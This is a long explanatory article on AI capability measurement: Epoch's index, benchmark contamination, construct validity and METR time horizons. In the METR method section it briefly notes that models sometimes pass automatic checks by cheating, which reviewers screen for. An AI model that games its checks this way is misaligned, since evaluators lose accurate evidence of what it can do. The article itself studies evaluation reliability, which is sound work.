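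The index has no fixed weights, so the number of tests in a field is only a rough guide to that field's influence. A saturated test such as WinoGrande, a set of simple common-sense questions, adds almost no information about a frontier model. Among tests that still separate models, those with steep slopes and consistent results have the most influence. For two benchmarks with equal noise and difficulty, influence on the estimated score of a model near that difficulty grows roughly with the square of the slope. ARC-AGI would then count about seven times as much as WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration.

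Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions would be the same. They also think their selection of benchmarks probably favoured subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. A different selection would produce a somewhat different index, and Anthropic has its own version.

Different sources don't always use the same harness, and when a model has several results on one test, Epoch AI takes the highest. The index therefore shows roughly what a model can do at its best, often with a lot of compute, but not whether a user could afford that performance.

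Despite these compromises, a single number predicts most scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the formula explained an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The exceptions followed a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A single number hides such differences, and *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four.

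### Does every point represent the same amount of progress?

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. This matters for any claim about the speed of progress, because we can only tell whether a trend is accelerating if the units stay the same size.

Critics reply that nobody has a scale of AI capability with equal intervals. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. The distances between models come from the S-shaped formula, and other formulas could fit the scores equally well.

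A second index could be defined to double for every 10 points on the first, so that models at 130, 140, 150 and 160 would score 1, 2, 4 and 8. With a matching change to the formula, it would predict the same result for every model on every benchmark. But a steady gain of 14 points a year on the first index would be a doubling about every nine months on the second. One chart would show steady progress and the other exponential growth, and no benchmark result could show which was right.

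Epoch AI has a reason for its choice, since equal steps on its scale multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a gain of 10 points multiplies those odds by about 7.4, whether the score rises from 12 to 50 percent or from 50 to 88. The unit therefore has a precise meaning, but only for benchmark results. IQ has a similar limitation. Psychologists built the IQ scale so that the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 115 and 130, but nobody has shown that the two gaps represent equal differences in intelligence.

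Critics also object that the tests change along with the models. Researchers write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and many of those added since 2024 focus on mathematics, programming and problems with several steps, which suit reasoning models. The formula can adjust for a test's difficulty and slope, but it assumes that scores on every test follow the same S-shape. If they don't, some of the acceleration could come from the new tests. The steady line for WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

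Epoch AI accepts part of the criticism, writing in its FAQ that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. It still holds that a change of slope indicates faster or slower progress. The best defence of the index is that many of its uses don't depend on the unit. Relabelling the scale without changing the order of the models doesn't change which model leads or how many months later a rival reaches the same level. Forecasts can also be unaffected, since extending the straight line on the first index predicts the same benchmark scores on the same dates as extending the doubling on the second. But the claim that AI has improved twice as fast since 2024 does depend on the unit, because it compares distances on separate parts of the scale.

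Models behind the frontier provide a rough test of whether the scale is stretched. If points above 130 were easier to gain than points below, any group of models would seem to improve faster after passing 130. Open-weight models, whose parameters the public can download, did not. They gained about 14 points a year from Meta's LLaMA-65B (109.7, February 2023) to its Llama 3.1-405B (129.0, July 2024), and about 13 points a year from there to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1, November 2025). This is some evidence against a stretched scale, but it is not conclusive, because open-weight models were catching up with the leaders in the first period, which could have hidden a later change.

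Even if the index had a perfect unit, an employer could not tell from a score of 174 what a model can do. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, but none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

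## How to test whether a benchmark gain is a gain in general ability

If a new model scores 85 percent on a set of programming tasks and its predecessor scored 70, the new model may have become better at many things, or only at those tasks. Tests that the developer did not train the model for can help distinguish the two. If the gain is general, the new model should also beat its predecessor on newly written programming tasks, and probably on legal questions and unfamiliar puzzles. If the gain came from practising those particular tasks, the lead should shrink on new programming tasks and disappear on everything else.

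Many benchmark gains reflect real improvement in some areas but not in general ability. A model can become a much better programmer without becoming any better at law, so a tester has to find out how far a gain extends as well as whether it is real.

### How closely different tests agree

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for those in different fields. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), scores on other benchmarks correctly predicted, in 83 percent of cases, which of two recent models would do better on a given benchmark.

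In 1904 Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the pattern in scores from the claim that one underlying ability causes it. Principal component analysis, the usual method for measuring the pattern, can't establish the cause.

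The method finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. Here are six made-up models and their scores on three tests.

| Model | Year | Translation | Vision | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 2023 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| C | 2023 | 35 | 35 | 50 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| E | 2026 | 65 | 80 | 65 |
| F | 2026 | 65 | 65 | 80 |

The calculation has three steps.

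1. Put the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every test here has an average of 55 and a standard deviation of about 16.6, so model A's scores become −0.30, −1.21 and −1.21.
2. Find the weights that make the weighted sum vary most, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The three tests follow the same pattern, so each gets the same weight, about 0.58. The weighted sum, called the first principal component, is −1.57 for each 2023 model and +1.57 for each 2026 model.
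3. Divide the variance of this component, 2.45, by the total variance. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the total is 3, and the first component explains 82 percent.

Three unrelated tests would have given 33 percent.

Real benchmarks give similar results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models on eight tests. The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three about 97 percent. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reported 79.4 percent for the first component across 96 model configurations and 12 tests, counting each effort setting of a model separately. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten tests, and a single factor explained 75 percent. Krakauer got 90 percent,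 but from only 19 models and five tests. In human mental tests, a single factor typically explains 40 to 60 percent.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, reports the lowest figure for AI, with the first component explaining about half the variance. The percentage also depends on how many tests a study includes, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the newer tests have less in common. With five unrelated tests, the first component would explain at least 20 percent of the variance, and with 12 it could explain as little as 8 percent.

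Epoch AI also found a second, weaker component of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title.

### Why unrelated skills can rise together

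In the made-up table, the first component depends only on the year, so all the 2023 models share one value and all the 2026 models share another. Within each year, a model that does better on one test does worse on the other two. For example, after subtracting each year's average, model A's scores are +10, −5 and −5. This subtraction lowers the correlation between any two tests from +0.73 to −0.50.

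Real models could produce a high correlation in the same way. Newer models are usually larger and trained on more and better data, so they may improve at both translation and chess even if neither skill helps the other. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations for this reason.

Researchers can control for a model's size or age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used each model's number of parameters to predict its scores on 19 sets of language and reasoning puzzles, then checked whether models that beat the prediction on one set also beat it on others. They often did, but controlling for size lowered the average correlation between sets from 0.64 to 0.48.

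Developers rarely publish the size of frontier models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. This reduced the largest factor's share of the variation shared by the tests from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. With so few models, the true effect of the adjustment could be anything from a slight rise to a drop of 33 points. Krakauer compared models from the same period. On four tests, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among the four released since September 2024. Reasoning models may have made abilities more specialised, but four models are too few to show this.

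These adjustments can also remove real general progress. In the made-up table, scores for all three skills rose by 30 points between 2023 and 2026. Subtracting the yearly averages removes that rise, whether it came from one improvement or three separate ones.

Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the contingent world, each skill takes separate work, which developers do because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on programming agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

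Predicting a benchmark's scores from other benchmarks is a stricter check than measuring correlations. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks designed to resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variance and three factors explained 81 percent. The three factors' small advantage reversed under some prediction methods. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between models on these four benchmarks.

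But developers may have trained for the benchmarks that Zhu left out, so the result can't distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and checking whether general capability predicts its scores. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what a model saw in training and so don't know what is unusual for it.

### How scores rise without general ability

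Contamination is the simplest way for a score to rise without any new ability. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not had the further training that makes a chatbot. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one programming problem.

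The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. For ERNIE, 96 percent of the programming test HumanEval and 80 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, counted as leaked. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
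|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The corrected score is probably too low, since the model could have solved some of the leaked problems without seeing them first. The method can also miss leaks, because a model may have memorised an item without writing it out.

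Exact recall is strong evidence of contamination, but few outsiders can test for it on closed models. One alternative is to remove part of a question and ask the model to restore it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this test to GPT-5.4 and two other frontier models. All three were much better at restoring items from existing benchmarks than at restoring newly generated ones.

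Developers can also train for a test without using its items, for example by training a model on thousands of similar tasks. The usual check is to change the test's tasks slightly and see whether scores fall. MaxxBench does this with 89 software tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, altering what each task requires or the code it starts from. Qin and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8 percent on the original tasks and 62.5 percent on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent.

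These drops could come from training aimed at DeepSWE or from the altered tasks being harder. When systems were tested on new, slightly harder ImageNet photographs, every system lost a similar amount and the ranking barely changed. Kimi and DeepSeek also lost similar amounts and kept their order.

A much larger drop for one model than for its rivals on a new version of a benchmark would be more reason to suspect that its earlier score overstated its general ability, though a harder test can also cause this. Grok 4.7 was 7 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 of the programming benchmark FrontierCode and 17 points behind on version 2.0, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The new version has larger tasks and stricter grading, so the gap may have widened only because the test better separates strong models from weaker ones. To rule this out, a tester would need new tasks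 of the same difficulty as the old ones, with the difficulty checked on people or on models that predate the original benchmark.

A model's own reasoning can provide more specific evidence. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line, grades answers with hidden tests. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges used in the hidden test. During normal work, it mentioned apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. This suggests that the hidden tests were in its training data, which would be contamination as well as preparation for the benchmark.

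Chollet and colleagues argue that a model can overfit even to a private test if its items closely resemble public ones. They believe this happened with the first two ARC benchmarks, perhaps by accident, but can't say how much it raised the scores. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recommends renaming the people in a question, changing the numbers and adding irrelevant clauses, then reporting scores on both the original and altered questions. Testers should choose these changes before they see any results, so they can't pick the changes that support their case.

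Selective reporting can raise a published score without any change in training. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In its simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to raise a model's share of the votes against an equal opponent from 50 percent to about 64 percent.

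When a company tries several versions of a model on Arena and publishes the best score, part of the gain can be luck. If ten identical models each had a random error of about 10 points in their scores, the highest score would be about 15 points too high on average. A fresh round of votes would remove that excess. The rest of the gain comes from choosing the version that Arena voters like best, and it would remain after a second vote but might not appear on other tests. A reader should therefore check whether the model with the published score is the one customers can use, how many versions the company tried, and whether independent tests agree.

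### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A score can be accurate and uncontaminated and still be a poor measure of the ability people care about. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about that ability. A mathematics test would have low construct validity if models failed it mainly because they misunderstood the required answer format.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers design benchmarks for language models. The team used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts then selected and assessed 445 benchmarks.

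- Of the papers, 78.2 percent defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness".
- Only 53.4 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- Only 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.
- Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

Another common weakness was the choice of items. More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on material that was easy to get. For example, an exam that forbids calculators will use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a high score on a test built from it doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend sampling items from a defined range of tasks, checking for contamination and analysing the models' errors.

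The review has limits. Most of the papers had only one expert reader, and agreement was only moderate on a sample that had two. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published outside the conferences. Its figures measure how often researchers reported good practice, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper contains no argument that it is.

A higher score on SWE-bench Verified may not reflect a gain in general software engineering ability. Epoch AI points out that an experienced engineer could finish about 90 percent of its tasks in under an hour, so it mostly measures small repairs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) added that the benchmark was contaminated and many of its tests were flawed, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that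 about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) argues that every ranking should come with audit results, including checks for leaks and a second score on only the sound tasks.

### Is intelligence the same as broad skill?

Even a valid test with new items measures a model's skill, and people disagree about whether skill amounts to intelligence. Chollet argued in 2019 that it does not, and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If one player needs 50 games to reach a given level at chess and another needs 5 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far better at learning. By this definition, a developer can make a system more skilled with enough training data without making it more intelligent.

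The ARC puzzles follow from this definition. They rely only on ideas that children usually have by age four, such as objects and simple counting.

The opposing view is that broad enough skill is all that matters. A company that needs a contract checked has no reason to care how many contracts the model saw in training. With enough data, developers may be able to cover nearly every useful task. Epoch AI calls how far this approach can go a "trillion dollar question". Chollet's side can reply that some of the most valuable work, such as original research, consists of problems with no training examples.

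Translation fits the broad-skill view well. The best models translate about as well as the professional translators at WMT, and the amount of text they trained on doesn't change how useful a translation is to its reader. A Chollet-style test would give a model a grammar, a word list and 100 example sentences in a language missing from its training data, then measure how well it translates. High scores in languages with little training text are closer to the result of such a test than high scores in German, but the models had still seen those languages.

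In vision, for example, models still had trouble with analogue clocks in early 2026. On the broad-skill view, a developer can fill this gap with more pictures of clocks. On Chollet's view, the number of pictures needed matters most, since a child can learn to tell the time from a few lessons.

Games offer the most direct evidence about learning. AlphaZero became very good at chess, but it learned very inefficiently, needing millions of practice games. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 are much better evidence of efficient learning, although the scoring rule ignores any practice on similar games during training, which Chollet's definition would count. The gains from repeated play of Earthborne Rangers, a much longer game, have been smaller.

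Evidence of broad skill is enough to support a forecast about jobs with plenty of training examples, but a forecast about original research also needs evidence that models can learn from few examples. Epoch AI points out that if skills don't transfer, developers have to pay for every improvement separately. In that case, forecasting benchmark scores partly means forecasting how much developers will spend.

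## How to express capability in hours of human work

A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score because it is measured in skilled human working time. METR published the first horizons in March 2025, and its chart of horizons by model release date has become one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress.

A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

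### From tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps.

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths, each with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about 3 seconds. One of the longest is to make a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours.
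2. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours.
3. Run the model on every task, usually six times, in a harness that gives it tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed the check by cheating.
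4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

METR chose to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people because models seemed to have most of the skills for single steps but struggled to carry out many steps in sequence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's plain-language summary of the paper, reports that models at the time succeeded on almost all tasks that took people less than 4 minutes and on fewer than 10 percent of those that took more than about 4 hours.

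Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. A higher *α* means a more capable model, and *β* controls how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. At 50 percent the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, whereas the index infers difficulty from the models' scores.

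Suppose a model attempts five made-up tasks six times each.

| Human time (minutes) | log₂ of the time | Successes in 6 runs | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 95% |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 83% |
| 64 | 6 | 4 | 56% |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0 | 8% |

A computer searches for the values of *α* and *β* that make these results most likely, and finds 4.32 and 0.68. Since 4.32/0.68 is 6.35, the horizon is 2 to the power 6.35, or about 82 minutes. METR's real fit also gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks, so a batch of crossword puzzles can't dominate the result.

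### Why the 80 percent horizon is much shorter

For an 80 percent chance of success, the left side of the formula is ln 4, or about 1.39. The exponent becomes (4.32 − 1.39)/0.68 = 4.31, and the horizon drops to about 20 minutes, a quarter of the 50 percent figure. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80 percent horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50 percent ones. At 99 percent, the made-up model's horizon would be about 45 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the results.

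The ratio between two horizons depends only on *β*. Real curves are shallow because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. If length alone decided whether a model succeeded, the curve would be very steep and the 50 and 80 percent horizons would almost coincide. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which put its horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a failed two-hour task again will therefore often help little, and learning which kinds of task the model can do will help more.

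### The series from March 2025 to November 2026

Of the 170 tasks in the first task set, 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks of between 1 minute and about 30 hours, and 7 were machine-learning research tasks of about eight hours. Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released since 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

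By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 of the models.

| Task set | Models released since | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 2019 | 196 days |
| Original, 170 tasks | 2023 | 165 days |
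| Version 1.1, 228 tasks | 2023 | 131 days |
| Original, 170 tasks | 2024 | 109 days |
| Version 1.1, 228 tasks | 2024 | 89 days |

Progress since 2023 looked faster on the new tasks, although the models were mostly the same. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, which made the line between them steeper. METR had also changed its harness, but three models tested on the new tasks had nearly the same horizons in both harnesses. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

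Within months, version 1.1 no longer had enough hard tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones.

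A doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and one of 3.6 months (about 110 days) means about 10 times a year. Much of the difference comes from the years each estimate covers, since the first includes the slow early period from 2019, which lengthens its doubling time. The newer estimate is close to what METR had already found for models released since 2024 on the original tasks, so the two figures don't show that progress tripled in speed between the two publications.

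Combining results from different versions of the task set is also a problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and 27 hours is 4.75 doublings more. Over roughly 20 months, that gives a doubling time of a little over four months instead of 3.6, but the four-month figure is less reliable because its two end points come from different task sets.

### Tasks that need judgement

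All the horizons above come from tasks that can be checked automatically. Much research work cannot be checked this way, and METR wanted to know whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to it. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They then gave models work that only people could grade.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

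The models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models now reach "borderline above the bar". The higher rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can be competent and still not worth building.

Ratings like these show the direction of progress but can't provide a doubling time, because nobody knows how much a model must improve to move from one rating to the next, or whether the step after that is larger. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. For now, the evidence is that models are better at tasks with checkable answers than at judgement tasks, and are improving at both.

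### How far off could a horizon be?

METR calculates its intervals by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing tasks and runs at random from its own data and refitting each time. For Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, a gap of about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest pace. The measurement therefore could not distinguish Opus 4.6 from much older or newer models. Lee suggested in April, when writing about this interval, that the chart might soon be obsolete.

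Such intervals are wide because a strong model fails on very few tasks, and those few determine where the curve crosses 50 percent. In the example with five made-up tasks, suppose a later model succeeds in all 18 runs of the three shortest tasks and in 5 of 6 runs of the 256-minute task. If it succeeds in 3 of 6 runs of the 1,024-minute task, its fitted horizon is about 16 hours. Two more successes on that task, out of 30 runs in total, would raise the horizon to about 78 hours, almost five times as long.

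More long tasks make the estimates more precise. With version 1.1, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. Choices in the analysis matter more when long tasks are scarce. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fit from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on older ones (METR, 2026).

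The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated the length of 29 percent of the 228 tasks because METR had no valid timings for them. The tasks of eight hours or more matter most for the newest models, but people had been timed successfully on only 5 of those 31.

Even a measured time can be too short, because METR averages only the successful attempts. In the original study, 272 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks failed. Suppose three people solve a task in two hours each and two others give up after six. METR would record the task's length as two hours, although a typical person would need longer.

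ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the series with these uncertainties included.

- Taking account of failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent.
- The intervals became 14 percent wider.
- A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 10 hours could then be anything from 4.3 to 23 hours.
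- The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is more robust. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, which moves the whole line on the chart up without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. Such an error would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose the one-minute tasks are timed correctly, the 16-hour tasks would take a typical person 32 hours, and the error grows steadily in between. Progress from one-minute to 16-hour tasks is then 9.9 doublings on METR's scale and 10.9 on the corrected one, over the same calendar time. Even with an error this large, the true doubling time would be only about 9 percent shorter than METR's estimate.

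Kwa and colleagues may have seen the opposite case when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and found a doubling time even shorter than seven months. They thought the annotators might have underestimated the lengths of the easier tasks more than those of the harder ones, which would make progress look too fast.

### Is each doubling equally hard?

The formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task doubles in length. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the relation between length and difficulty from METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

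This may explain some of the rapid growth in 2024. On version 1.1, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later. That is three and a half doublings, most of them in the range where doublings were easiest. That range can't have inflated growth since then, because all the leading models have been above it.

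Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their curve predicts held-out results better than METR's, and they recommend publishing each model's full success curve alongside its horizon.

### Are the tasks like real work?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is the best-known published criticism. It objects to unrealistic tasks, possible contamination and the way METR collected its human completion times. METR accepts much of the first objection. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite measure of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

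Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their scores improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This supports the trend more than the time horizons themselves. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, however, so the comparison can't rule out slower progress on truly open-ended work. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR took tasks from real open-source projects and reviewed the models' work as a whole. The models did substantially worse than automatic scoring had suggested.

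Another objection is that the people METR timed were new to each task, whereas an employee already knows the company's code and habits. On repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor 10 hours might therefore take a maintainer between 33 minutes and 2 hours. For this reason, METR advises readers to compare a horizon with the work of a new hire or freelancer. The same model would have a much shorter horizon if it were measured against an experienced employee's time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures inside OpenAI and Google that the gap with real work is even larger.

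Contamination is harder to judge. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the paper on HCAST, METR's main task suite, describes every task. It also notes that the original set had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests. METR keeps the contents of most tasks private, which makes it difficult to train on the tasks themselves but not on similar ones. The tasks added in 2026 should make such targeting less effective, because no small group of tasks now covers so much of the scale.

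### Horizons outside software

Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR chose them partly because models were relatively good at text and code, so the chart tracks one of AI's strongest fields. METR's standard caveat is that a two-hour horizon does not measure whether a model can do the other things a person can do in two hours.

In July 2025, METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues extended the method to benchmarks in other fields. These horizons are rougher than the software ones because many of the task lengths had to be estimated. For science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming, horizons ranged from about 50 minutes to a little over three hours and were doubling every two to six months. For visual computer use, where a model reads a screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter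 than for software but were growing at a similar rate. A model with a software horizon of 100 minutes would have a computer-use horizon of only 1 to 2.5 minutes.

With a doubling time of four months, a field 40 to 100 times behind would need 21 to 27 months to reach software's mid-2025 level. Models have since become far better at finding buttons and icons in screenshots, which removes one obstacle, but completing a long job on screen also requires planning and recovering from mistakes.

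Self-driving improved much more slowly in the same comparison, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a single horizon for "AI" is meaningless unless the writer names the field.

In some fields, the time a task takes people is also a poor measure of its difficulty. METR counts only tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and so is translating 1,000 unrelated reports that take an hour each. A difficult eight-line poem may take a translator days, but the translator spends that time choosing between possible versions, so a longer time horizon on software tasks gives little reason to expect a better translation.

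## How to check benchmark trends against real work

The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) come from tests, but most forecasts are about work. Since 2025, researchers have also measured AI on jobs that somebody needed done. METR ran a randomised trial with software developers, and the Remote Labor Index tested AI agents on real freelance projects. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how their own staff use AI.

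### Why a test is easier than a job

A typical SWE-bench task describes a fault, supplies the code and scores the repair with hidden tests. At a company, the same fault might start as a complaint that the website "feels slow". The engineer has to find the cause, ask whether a colleague is already rewriting that part, and learn why somebody chose an odd design four years ago. Most benchmarks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and involve no colleagues or long history.

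The differences in goals and history should matter less as models improve. A better model can work out what a vague request means, or ask. It can also read years of code and messages faster than a new employee if the company gives it access, but it will still lack knowledge that nobody wrote down.

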